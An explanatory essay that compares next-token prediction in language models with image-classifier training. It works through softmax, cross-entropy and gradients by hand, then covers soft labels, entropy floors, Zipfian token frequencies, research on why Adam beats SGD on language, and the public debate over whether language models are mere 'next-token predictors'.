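# Whether next-token prediction is the same process as classifier training, and what that shows about capabilities

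## Classifiers, language models and the claim that they are trained the same way

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. In the first and broadest stage of training, developers use a method that researchers had already used for years to train networks to sort photographs into categories. The network produces a set of probabilities, a formula scores them against the right answer, and a small adjustment to the network makes the right answer more probable next time.

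In one fairly precise sense, a language model is a classifier with a very long list of categories. Some writers therefore expect little of language models, while others point to how much such a simple method has already achieved and expect it to produce nearly every capability.

### Training a classifier on photographs

A *classifier* is a model that takes an input and assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the input is a colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 high. The network receives the photograph as 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. It combines these numbers, layer after layer, with a large set of adjustable values (its parameters) and produces one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.30 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.20 for horse.

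Someone has already recorded that the photograph shows a cat, and this record is the *label*. The training program compares the probabilities with the label using the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the probability of the labelled class shrinks. It then shifts the parameters slightly in a direction that lowers the penalty. On the same photograph the network might now give 0.32 to cat, 0.49 to dog and 0.19 to horse. Training repeats this step many times over many photographs. The developer hopes that the network will also do well on photographs outside the training set. The procedure is the same for three classes as for the thousand in the most common version of ImageNet, a standard collection for this work.

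### Training a language model on a sentence

If the last word of the sentence "The ferry leaves the island at noon" is hidden, the visible part is the *context*, the text that comes before what is to be predicted. The classes are *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and predicts.

Developers commonly build the list of tokens by starting from single characters, a method that *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a size the developer chose in advance. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens.

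Given "The ferry leaves the island at", the network produces 50,257 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Perhaps "night" gets 0.07, "noon" gets 0.04 and thousands of unlikely tokens share most of the rest. The label is the token that came next in the text, "noon". The training program computes the cross-entropy loss and adjusts the parameters, which slightly raises the probability of "noon" after this context. *Next-token prediction* means training a model to give high probability to the token that actually follows each context.

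One sentence provides several examples of this kind. "The" is a context for "ferry", "The ferry" is a context for "leaves", and so on, which makes six predictions if every word is a single token. The network can make all six in one pass because its design prevents the computation at each position from using later tokens, which include the answer.

Next-token prediction is similar enough to the photograph example that researchers routinely describe it in the vocabulary of classification. *Truth Serum* (2022), a paper on attacks that tamper with training data, defines a classifier as a learned function from an input to a list of class probabilities, then adds that "causal language models are sequential classifiers". ("Causal" means that each prediction uses only the tokens before it.) In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues use the name "classification head" for the last part of the network,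 which turns its internal numbers into token probabilities.

In everyday speech, a classifier is a product that sorts things, such as a spam filter or software that groups photographs by who is in them. Researchers who call a language model a classifier are referring more narrowly to how it is trained. During training, the network gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, and a penalty is calculated by comparing those probabilities with a label. The finished network doesn't have to be used for sorting, so a model that only writes computer programs can be a classifier in this sense.

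### Pretraining and post-training

*Pretraining* is next-token prediction on a large body of text, and it produces a *base model*. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an early 2026 column in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2. The model continued as though the words came from the middle of a history book, with an invented president who resigned under fire and won a seat in Congress in 1887. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued that text too, with a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. Piper acknowledged that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, but a stronger base model learns from the same sort of text, in which a question is often followed by something other than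 its answer.

*Post-training* covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. In instruction tuning, they train it to carry out a request instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole responses, and the training program makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

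In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) wrote simplified program loops for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Both loops include an instruction to make a certain token more likely after the tokens before it. Pretraining does this because the token appeared in the training text, while reinforcement learning does it because a response containing the token earned a high reward. The finished chatbot still produces one token at a time, which is partly why people disagree about whether "next-token predictor" remains a fair description.

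### Three versions of the continuity claim

The *continuity claim* is that language-model training differs from classifier training only in degree, with more classes, more examples and a bigger network. Its defenders and critics often have different propositions in mind, so it helps to name them separately.

1. The step version: the training step is the same.
2. The learning version: the networks learn in the same way.
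3. The capability version: the resulting capabilities have the same limits.

The step version concerns the arithmetic of training, and researchers widely support it as a statement about pretraining. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) describes next-token prediction as classification over the entire vocabulary. Buchanan and colleagues note how similar the language-model loss is to a loss for classifying images. They also compare several network designs on image classification with ImageNet and next-token prediction with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using the same optimization procedure for both tasks.

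Next-token prediction is still a form of classification, but the match with ordinary classifier training needs two qualifications. The main difference Buchanan and colleagues identify is that a language model's loss covers a whole sequence of connected predictions, whereas the usual image classifier learns from unrelated examples. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) keeps the word "classification" but changes what counts as a label. Because the same context can precede different tokens, the paper pairs each distinct context with the probabilities of the tokens that followed it in the training text.

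The learning version is the stronger claim that the training steps lead a language model and an image classifier to learn the same sort of regularity in the same sort of way. This can be false even if the step version is true, as a single image classifier shows. Suppose a developer trains the cat, dog and horse network twice from scratch, first with the correct labels and then with labels assigned at random, so that one cat may be labeled a horse and the next a dog. Both runs use the same loss and the same kind of adjustment at every step. In the first run, the network can lower its loss by finding features that cats share. In the second, no shared features predict the labels, so the network can reach a low loss only by memorizing details of individual photographs, and it will do no better than chance on new ones. The training step alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network finds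 a general rule or memorizes its examples. That also depends on the data and on the network's design and size.

The capability version of the claim is about what the finished model can do. A classifier for handwritten digits can return only one of ten answers, whatever image it receives. A base model trained by the same step, but on text, can produce a letter of complaint. The user supplies an opening, and the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Twenty tokens from GPT-2's list can make about 10^94 different sequences. Most of them are gibberish, but the learned probabilities steer the program towards the few that read like English. The two models share a training step but differ in what they can do, because one has digits as its classes and the other has tokens, and because people use the probabilities differently.

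Someone could also accept the learning version and reject the capability version. Two networks might both learn whatever regularities help with prediction, but if one trained on photographs of animals and the other on millions of pages of law, medicine and computer code, their abilities would have little in common.

### Two opposite uses of the claim

The dismissive argument starts from what classifiers are supposed to be.

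1. Classifiers only match patterns.
2. A language model is a classifier.
3. Therefore a language model only matches patterns.

The word "classifier" rarely appears in public debate. Piper listed some of the phrases people use instead, including "word guessing program", "stochastic parrot" and "spicy autocomplete". The column mainly criticized a June 2025 article in The Atlantic, in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce writing by making statistically informed guesses about which word is likely to follow another, not by thinking. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) similarly described a language model as a set of numerical rules "optimized to shift words to their most plausible neighbors".

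The argument's conclusion, that a language model "only matches patterns", can mean two things. Salvaggio granted that language models certainly do things, but objected to inferring a humanlike process from the results. On that reading, the phrase describes what goes on inside the model. Harper's article has since been used to answer the prediction that AI will soon transform employment, and according to Piper, Harper used it that way himself. For that purpose, the phrase has to mean that there are jobs the model cannot do, which is a claim about capabilities.

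The optimistic argument starts from the record.

1. The same simple training process has kept yielding new abilities as developers scaled it up.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. Therefore it will yield the abilities that are still missing.

Scaling up means using larger networks, more data and more computation. Its most direct effect is to lower the loss. Buchanan and colleagues report that, on text held back from training, one language-model design had a loss of 3.20 with 110 million parameters, 2.88 with 304 million and 2.72 with 655 million. Falling losses are not enough to establish the premise of the optimistic argument, which is that bigger models came to do things that smaller ones could not.

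How simple and constant the training process has been depends on where its history begins. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* traces it to the perceptron, an algorithm designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt in the late 1950s. The perceptron adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. The article describes today's language models as perceptrons stacked higher than Rosenblatt could have imagined.

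Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a prominent optimist in this debate. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that if exponential progress continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He said it was "not certain" that progress would continue this way, but cited a decade-long track record as evidence that it would. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he said that pretraining was still giving gains and that reinforcement learning now showed the same pattern. The process he describes is therefore wider than next-token prediction, so it helps to check which process an optimist means.

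A milder form of the argument appears in the AGI Friday newsletter post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, which argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so training on human writing sets no clear ceiling on how capable a model can become. The post does not predict how capable any given model will be.

The debate continued in 2026. Piper's column argued that next-token prediction is only the first stage of training and that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from later stages. One reader replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage and that the later stages only shift their predictions. On 26 February, Scott Alexander responded to that reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that it confuses the process that shaped a model with what the model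 does internally, and that human brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input.

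## The training step they share

The training step is short enough to work through by hand, once for a photograph and once for a sentence.

### From the input to a score for each class

A photograph reaches the network as pixel values, which are already numbers. For text, the program has to look up each token in a table that gives every token its own list of numbers. The layers before the last one then turn the input into a *feature vector*, the list of numbers the last layer uses to make its prediction.

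The final linear output layer holds one list of weights for each class. To score a class, the program multiplies each feature by its weight for that class, adds up the products and usually adds a constant.

The output layer is larger for text than for images, but it works the same way. In *Deep learning for pedestrians*, Boué (2018) worked out by hand the calculations for training a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With 84 features and 10 classes, its output layer has 850 adjustable values. Boué (2025), in a follow-up with the same main title, did the same for a cut-down GPT-2 with 768 features and 50,257 classes, which give its output layer 38,647,633 adjustable values.

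The earlier layers differ more. The digit network uses convolutions, which detect small patterns in each patch of an image. GPT-2 is a transformer, a design in which the calculation at each token can use earlier tokens. Transformers can classify images too, so this isn't a fixed difference between images and text.

### From the scores to a correction

Suppose a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes gives a photograph the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1. It then divides each result by their total, 11.107, to get probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

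The label is "cat". The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label:

loss = −log(0.665) = 0.408

If the label had been "fox", the loss would have been −log(0.090), or 2.408. The loss approaches zero as the label's probability approaches one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The training program now needs the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. Writing out the softmax inside the logarithm splits the loss into two terms:

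loss = log(e^cat score + e^dog score + e^fox score) − cat score

Raising any score by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount multiplied by the class's current probability. The second term involves only the label's score, and raising that score lowers the loss by the same amount. The gradient for each class is therefore its predicted probability, minus one if the class is the label:

gradient = (0.665 − 1, 0.245, 0.090) = (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090)

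The negative number for cat means that a higher cat score would lower the loss. The positive numbers mean that the dog and fox scores should fall, and dog's should fall further because the network gave it more probability. The loss contains no separate penalty for wrong answers. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that cross-entropy lowers the probabilities of wrong tokens only indirectly, because softmax forces the probabilities to sum to one.

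Subtracting this gradient directly from the scores would change them to 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, raising cat's probability to 0.772 and lowering the loss to 0.258. But the network computes the scores using its parameters, so the program has to change those instead. In the output layer, it shifts cat's weights slightly towards the photograph's feature vector and shifts the weights for dog and fox away from it. It also calculates how the loss depends on each feature, then on each value in the layer before, and so on back to the input. This procedure, *backpropagation*, gives the direction in which to shift each parameter.

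In a simplified next-token example, the input is "The cat sat on the" and the only possible next words are "mat", "sofa" and "roof". The network gives them the scores 2, 1 and 0, and the text continues with "mat". The probabilities are again 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the loss is 0.408 and the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). With GPT-2's full list of tokens, the gradient would have one entry for each token, and only the entry for "mat" would be negative. Boué's two derivations, one for digits and one for tokens, reach the same expression for this gradient, which is the predicted probabilities minus the true label, with the label written as a one for the correct class and zeros for the rest.

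The loss does not depend on what the classes mean. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* notes that cross-entropy does not account for which classes are close to each other. If "mat" gets a probability of 0.665, the loss is 0.408 whether the rest goes to "rug" or to "parliament". Likewise, if an image classifier gives the correct class, "cat", a certain probability, its loss is the same whether the rest goes to "fox" or to "lorry".

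### Why many classifications add up to a model of whole texts

A text contains many positions, and pretraining adds up the losses for all of them. For a text of four tokens, the total is:

loss = −log P(2nd token, given the 1st) − log P(3rd, given the first two) − log P(4th, given the first three)

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) writes the loss as a sum of this kind and notes that implementations usually take the average instead. If the texts are all the same length, averaging rescales the loss without changing which model has the lowest loss.

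The sum of the losses is also the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If a model gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word of a text, "bark" 0.2 after "Dogs", and "loudly" 0.05 after "Dogs bark", then the probability of the whole text is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0001. The three losses are 4.605, 1.609 and 2.996. They add up to 9.210, which equals −log(0.0001) because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

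The classification losses therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the whole text's probability under the model. This logarithm is called the text's *log-likelihood*. Any change that lowers the sum makes the whole text more probable under the model.

Nothing comes before the first token, so the program has no prediction to score there, and the sum gives the probability of the rest of the text given its first token. Buchanan and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to put a start-of-document marker before every text so that the first real token has a context too.

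The probabilities of all possible texts of a given length also sum to one, as in any probability distribution. For example, if the only tokens are A and B, and A comes first with probability 0.6, then the probabilities of the two-token texts AA and AB sum to 0.6, and those of BA and BB sum to 0.4. Each later token divides the probability of the text before it in the same way, so the total is still one for longer texts.

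Course material from Calvin University defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, in which "tell me a story" might be twice as probable as "tell me a joke". It then calls the training "a classification task". Both descriptions fit the same model because, by the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

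The chain rule also works in reverse. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) notes that a suitable next-token predictor can represent any distribution over sequences. So predicting one token at a time doesn't, in principle, rule out any pattern in text.

That result describes what a predictor could represent with unlimited computation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates why limits on computation matter with a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily write such texts by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token predictor is given the product first, so it has to factor it to give the right continuation a high probability. Both methods would produce each text with the same probability. But if factoring is as hard as mathematicians generally believe,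 prediction takes far more computation, and a model of any fixed size will fail once the numbers are large enough.

### Discriminative and generative models

Adding up an ordinary image classifier's losses also gives a log-likelihood, but only of the labels given the images. Boué's paper on the digit classifier derives the loss by assuming that the examples are independent and multiplying the probabilities of the correct labels across a batch. The network assigns no probability to the images themselves, because it never has to predict them.

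In text, "bark" is the label at one position and part of the context at the next. Every token in the document is a label once, so the product of the predicted probabilities covers the whole text. The chain rule also doesn't require the predictions to be independent.

Statisticians call a model *discriminative* if it gives the probability of a label for a given input, and *generative* if it assigns a probability to the input itself, or to the input and label together.

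A generative model can perform the same task as a discriminative model. Suppose a generative model of email assigns a particular message a probability of three in a billion as spam and one in a billion as ordinary mail. Dividing each figure by their total gives a 75% chance that the message is spam. The reverse calculation is impossible because the 75% figure contains no information about how likely anyone was to write that message.

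An image classifier is discriminative, so its class probabilities sum to one for any input. Boué notes that such a network has to choose among its known classes even when the image shows an unfamiliar object or is meaningless. A language model, by contrast, can give a meaningless string of tokens a low probability as a whole, because its distribution covers the string itself.

Each single prediction of a language model is discriminative, because it gives the probability of a token for a given context. The predictions form a generative model only when multiplied together. Whether a model is discriminative or generative depends on what it predicts, not on whether the data are words or pictures. A network that reads a film review and outputs "positive" or "negative" is discriminative even though it works on text. A network that treats pixels as tokens and predicts each pixel of an image from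 the earlier ones is a generative model of images.

### How many classes, how many examples and whose labels

GPT-2 has about 50 times as many classes as the usual version of ImageNet, whose training set Boué puts at 1.2 million images.

The number of labelled examples has grown much more. C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, contains 156 billion tokens (Wollowski, 2025, *Large Language Models*, lecture slides). Nearly every token serves as a label, so C4 has about 130,000 labels for each labelled photograph in ImageNet. Clawdemy's online lesson *Pretraining* gives 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and roughly 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The larger figure is more than 30 million times the ImageNet count. These ratios are rough because neighbouring positions in a text share most of their context, while photographs are separate examples.

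Text could grow this far because nobody has to label it. In ordinary supervised learning, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, people attach the correct class to each training example by hand. For text, the program only has to copy the list of tokens and shift it by one place, as with the ferry sentence:

| Last token of the context | The | ferry | leaves | the | island | at |
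|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ferry | leaves | the | island | at | noon |

Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe the natural sequence of words as "its own supervision", and researchers call the method *self-supervised* learning. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, accepts that name as strictly correct but analyses next-token prediction as supervised learning because it uses the same loss. The disagreement is only about where the labels come from. People still produce them, but by writing, usually with no thought of training a model.

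The labels also differ, because an ImageNet label is a judgement about what the photograph shows, while the label "noon" is the word one writer put next. Another writer might have continued the same words with "dawn".

### Shannon, maximum entropy and neural networks

Next-word prediction is older than neural image recognition. Buchanan and colleagues trace it to Andrey Markov, who modelled text as a chain in which each symbol depends on the previous ones, and to Claude Shannon. In 1948 Shannon proposed a look-up table giving the probability of each character after the few characters before it. Researchers can fill in such a table by counting, without gradients, but it soon becomes too large to be practical as the context gets longer. A table for contexts of three GPT-2 tokens would need about 127 trillion rows.

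In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and estimated how predictable English is from the number of guesses they needed. He treated prediction as a measure of how much a reader knows about the language.

In the 1990s, researchers including Ronald Rosenfeld built maximum-entropy language models. These scored each possible next word using hand-designed features, such as whether a related word had appeared earlier in the document, and then turned the scores into probabilities. Ferraro's course slides, *Classification Building Block*, list "maximum entropy models", "softmax regression" and "multinomial logistic regression" as names for the same kind of model. A maximum-entropy language model was therefore already a softmax classifier with words as its classes.

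Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). Their network learned a list of numbers for each word, combined the lists for the preceding words and applied softmax to the resulting scores. The paper appeared nine years before the AlexNet network won the 2012 ImageNet competition and drew wide attention to neural image classifiers.

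Later language models kept the softmax output and changed the layers beneath it. In a newer draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a large language model as a much larger version of these earlier predictors. One difference they note is that the context has grown from a handful of words to thousands or tens of thousands.

### Turning one kind of model into the other

Researchers can rebuild an image classifier as a next-token predictor because the two kinds of training share so much. In *Object Recognition as Next Token Prediction*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual output layer, which has one list of weights for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with the output weights of LLaMA, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An image network turns a photograph into 256 lists of numbers, which go into the language model as though they were tokens,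 followed by the prompt "the objects in the image are". The model then predicts the name of an object.

A name can take more than one token. LLaMA splits "sofa" into "so" and "fa", so the probability of the label is the probability of "so" multiplied by the probability of "fa" after "so". If these were 0.3 and 0.9, the probability of "sofa" would be 0.27. Yue and colleagues trained the system with cross-entropy loss on up to 70 million image-caption pairs. The labels were nouns from the captions, so this data didn't need annotators either.

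The system no longer needs a fixed list of objects, because it can write any name its tokens can form. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) also uses a model that writes object names token by token. Both systems assign probabilities to names but not to the photograph, so they remain discriminative models of images even though a language model produces the answer.

A language model can classify text without any change to its parameters. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context is "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". The user compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and picks the higher one. If the model gave them 0.06 and 0.02, dividing each by their sum would give 0.75 and 0.25. Applying softmax to the two tokens' logits alone would give the same result, so the user has in effect reduced the model's classes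 from its whole vocabulary to two.

Jurafsky and Martin add that prompts usually work better when they state the permitted answers, for example by offering "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" and ending with an open bracket. The wording matters because the model is still predicting how a text continues. If another word continues the prompt more naturally, "positive" and "negative" may both have tiny probabilities, and comparing them is less informative.

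### How far the step version holds

For pretraining, the step version of the continuity claim is correct. Once the network has produced its scores, the softmax, the loss and the gradient are the same for a token as for a photograph. The training loop around them is ordinary too. The publisher Manning, summarizing a book chapter on building a language model, calls it "a standard procedure in deep learning" and says it uses AdamW to update the parameters. Yue and colleagues also used AdamW to train their image system.

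The claim that the two share a training step also applies to part of post-training. Boué notes that supervised fine-tuning, the usual form of instruction tuning, uses the same shifted labels as pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate comparison because its corrections depend on rewards.

The second premise of the dismissive argument, that a language model is a classifier, is therefore true of pretraining. But "classifier" now covers both models that choose among ten digits and models that give a probability to every possible document. Anyone who argues that classifiers can only match patterns has to show that this is true of both.

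## How the labels in text differ from the labels on images

The same training steps can teach a network something different if the labels change, as in the example of the animal classifier with random labels. The learning version of the continuity claim therefore depends on how the labels in text compare with the labels on photographs. In text, several tokens can correctly follow the same context, and some tokens are thousands of times more common than others. Researchers have measured how both facts affect training, and have compared the feature vectors that image classifiers and language models produce by the end of training.

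### One context with several correct labels

ImageNet records one label for each photograph, whereas a body of text can contain the same context many times with different tokens after it. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". A training set might contain these words four times, followed by "doctor" twice, "lawyer" once and "reviewer" once.

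The training program treats these as four examples with one label each. The average loss would be the same if it treated them as one example labeled 50% "doctor", 25% "lawyer" and 25% "reviewer", because a network gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context. A label that spreads its weight over several classes is a *soft label*. Thrampoulidis describes next-token prediction as classification with *sparse* soft labels, meaning that most of the vocabulary gets a weight of zero, including words like "run" and "and" that never follow this context.

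No prediction can bring the loss on these four examples down to zero. The arithmetic is simplest in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one quarter gives 2 bits. A model that predicts the exact proportions has losses of 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits, an average of 1.5. Other predictions do worse:

| Probabilities for doctor, lawyer, reviewer | Average loss | Accuracy of the top choice |
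|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 bits | 50% |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 bits | 50% |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.24 bits | 50% |

The 1.5 bits are the *entropy floor*, the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor because different tokens can follow the same context. Thrampoulidis writes the training loss as this floor plus a mismatch penalty, which is zero only if the predicted probabilities equal the observed proportions for every context. The overconfident model in the last row has a mismatch penalty of 0.74 bits.

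Accuracy, the usual score for an image classifier, is also limited here. A program that always picks "doctor" is right half the time, and nothing in the context would let it do better. All three models in the table reach that limit, although only one has learned the proportions.

### What training converges to

Suppose the model already predicts 0.50 for "doctor" and 0.25 each for "lawyer" and "reviewer". The rule used for photographs then gives a gradient of (−0.50, 0.25, 0.25) for each of the two "doctor" examples, (0.50, −0.75, 0.25) for the "lawyer" example and (0.50, 0.25, −0.75) for the "reviewer" example. Each example still pushes the scores up and down, but the four gradients add up to zero.

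Softmax makes "doctor" twice as probable as "lawyer" when the score for "doctor" is higher by log 2, or about 0.693. "Lawyer" and "reviewer" need equal scores. Training can reach these gaps because they are finite. But "run" needs a probability of zero, and softmax gives every token a probability above zero. If its score is 10 below that of "doctor", "run" still gets about 0.00002. The gap therefore keeps growing for as long as training continues, and the loss approaches the floor without reaching it.

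Thrampoulidis proved that gradient descent does both in a linear model, where only the output layer is trained, on fixed feature vectors. One part of the weights converges to finite values that reproduce the observed proportions. The other part grows without limit, raising the scores of all the observed continuations of a context equally above those of tokens that never followed it. It grows in the direction with the largest *margin*, the one that maximizes the smallest gap between the scores of an observed token and an unobserved one for weights of a given overall size.

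One-label classification has only the growing part. If "cat" is the only correct class for a photograph, its lead over every other class can keep growing as long as training continues, and the loss tends to zero. Earlier research showed that a linear classifier with one label per example also moves towards the largest margin, if some setting of its weights classifies every example correctly. The two kinds of training therefore separate right answers from wrong ones in much the same way, but next-token prediction also has to learn the odds among several right answers.

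The proof guarantees this outcome if the network has more features than there are distinct contexts. Real language models have far fewer. GPT-2's small version has 768 features, while a large training set has billions of contexts. The condition isn't always necessary, since a test with three contexts and only two features also behaved as Thrampoulidis predicted. The theorem is best read as describing what the loss favours when a network has enough features, rather than the exact weights of a chatbot.

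### Whether contexts repeat often enough to matter

One objection is that long contexts almost never repeat. The first twenty words of a newspaper article are probably unique. If every context in the training set were unique, every soft label would give 100% to one token and the floor on the training loss would be zero. Next-token prediction would then be ordinary one-label classification.

Thrampoulidis calls that extreme "essentially improbable" in practice, and for short contexts this is clearly right. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated for research on small models. Wu and Papyan (2024) report in *Linguistic Collapse* that over half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time" and that a comma follows in only three quarters of those. After that phrase, the floor is at least 0.81 bits.

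Sathe and Sarawagi (2024), in *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*, concede that long contexts rarely repeat, so they kept the usual single labels for those and used soft labels only for short ones. Before training, they counted how often each token followed each short sequence in the whole training set. They then trained the model to match those proportions. The resulting model predicted held-out text as well as one trained the ordinary way, after nearly 50% fewer training steps.

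According to Sathe and Sarawagi, ordinary training should converge to the same proportions for these short contexts, but it estimates them from one label at a time, each a noisy sample. Their result supports the soft-label description, since providing the proportions directly would help little if ordinary training weren't already moving the model towards them.

A network doesn't treat different long contexts as unrelated. "She is excellent at her role as a" and "She is brilliant in her role as a" are different strings, but a trained network will probably give them similar feature vectors. A training update that makes "doctor" more probable after one therefore makes it more probable after the other. If their labels differ, the network would have to memorize small differences between the strings to bring the loss to zero on both.

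Memorizing text also helps little if that text never appears again. Wu and Papyan note that developers rarely train a language model for more than a few passes over its data. On new text, the floor comes from the variety of things people write after similar words, even if no exact context repeats. The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for the theorem, which counts identical contexts, than for the claim that language models learn proportions.

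### Common tokens, rare tokens and the Adam optimizer

Standard image collections such as ImageNet have similar numbers of examples in each class because researchers built them that way, but word frequencies in text are roughly Zipfian: the second most common word is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of a text and the 10,000th about one token in 114,000. The tokens ranked below the first thousand would still make up about a third of the text together.

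This unevenness may help explain the long-standing puzzle of why Adam has usually beaten plain gradient descent by a wide margin on language but by little or nothing on images. Both are optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size. Adam also divides each parameter's change by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradient, so parameters with tiny gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. AdamW, which trained both kinds of model described earlier, is a variant of Adam.

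In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and tracked its loss separately for common and rare tokens. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of examples, the loss on the rarest tokens hardly fell. With Adam, the loss fell for both common and rare tokens.

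If the labels cause the gap, image classifiers trained on equally uneven labels should show it too. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes. They kept about 5,000 images in each original class and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each. To make a new class, they copied existing images and added a barcode-like pattern in one corner. Half the data then belonged to classes that were a thousand times rarer than the original ones.

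On the original MNIST, gradient descent and Adam both brought the training loss to zero. On the altered version, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both halves. The researchers also compared two ImageNet samples of similar size, one with class frequencies that followed Zipf's law and one with evenly balanced classes. The two optimizers performed similarly on the balanced sample, but Adam did better on the uneven one. Adam's advantage appeared with both a convolutional network and transformers trained on images, so it doesn't depend on the design that language models use.

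The gap even appeared in a linear model whose inputs were random numbers unrelated to their labels. The model could only memorize which label went with which example, and gradient descent was still slower on the rare classes.

Kunstner and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified problem in which each class has one parameter that should reach zero. At every step, gradient descent multiplies the parameter by:

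1 − (step size × class frequency)

In the altered MNIST, a digit class has a frequency of 0.05 and an added class 0.00005. With a step size of 20, the digit's parameter reaches zero in one step, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. The added class's parameter shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 693 steps to halve. A much larger step size would speed this up, but would make the digit's parameter overshoot zero further each time. *Sign descent*, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the direction of each gradient, not its size, so class frequency doesn't affect how far each parameter moves per step.

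Kunstner and colleagues also studied a simple softmax classifier in which all the examples of a class are identical. They proved that under an idealized form of gradient descent with tiny steps, a class that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to reach the same low loss, while under sign descent the time doesn't depend on how rare the class is. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent. They also found that gradient descent can still fit rare examples quickly if their inputs have almost nothing in common with those of other classes.

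### Whether batch size explains the gap instead

Kunstner and colleagues computed the gradient on the whole training set before every step, and gradient descent still learned rare tokens poorly. The problem therefore doesn't come only from small random batches often missing those tokens.

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) tuned many language-model training runs and found that SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. Token frequencies are the same whatever the batch size, so uneven frequencies alone can't explain why the gap between SGD and Adam depends on batch size.

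*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) found the same dependence on batch size with the total number of training examples held fixed. As the batches grew, the advantage moved from SGD to Adam. Adam also had an advantage on HG38, a human genome dataset with a small vocabulary whose tokens are nearly equally common, so the gap doesn't require uneven token frequencies. The paper concludes that none of the proposed causes fully explains the gap.

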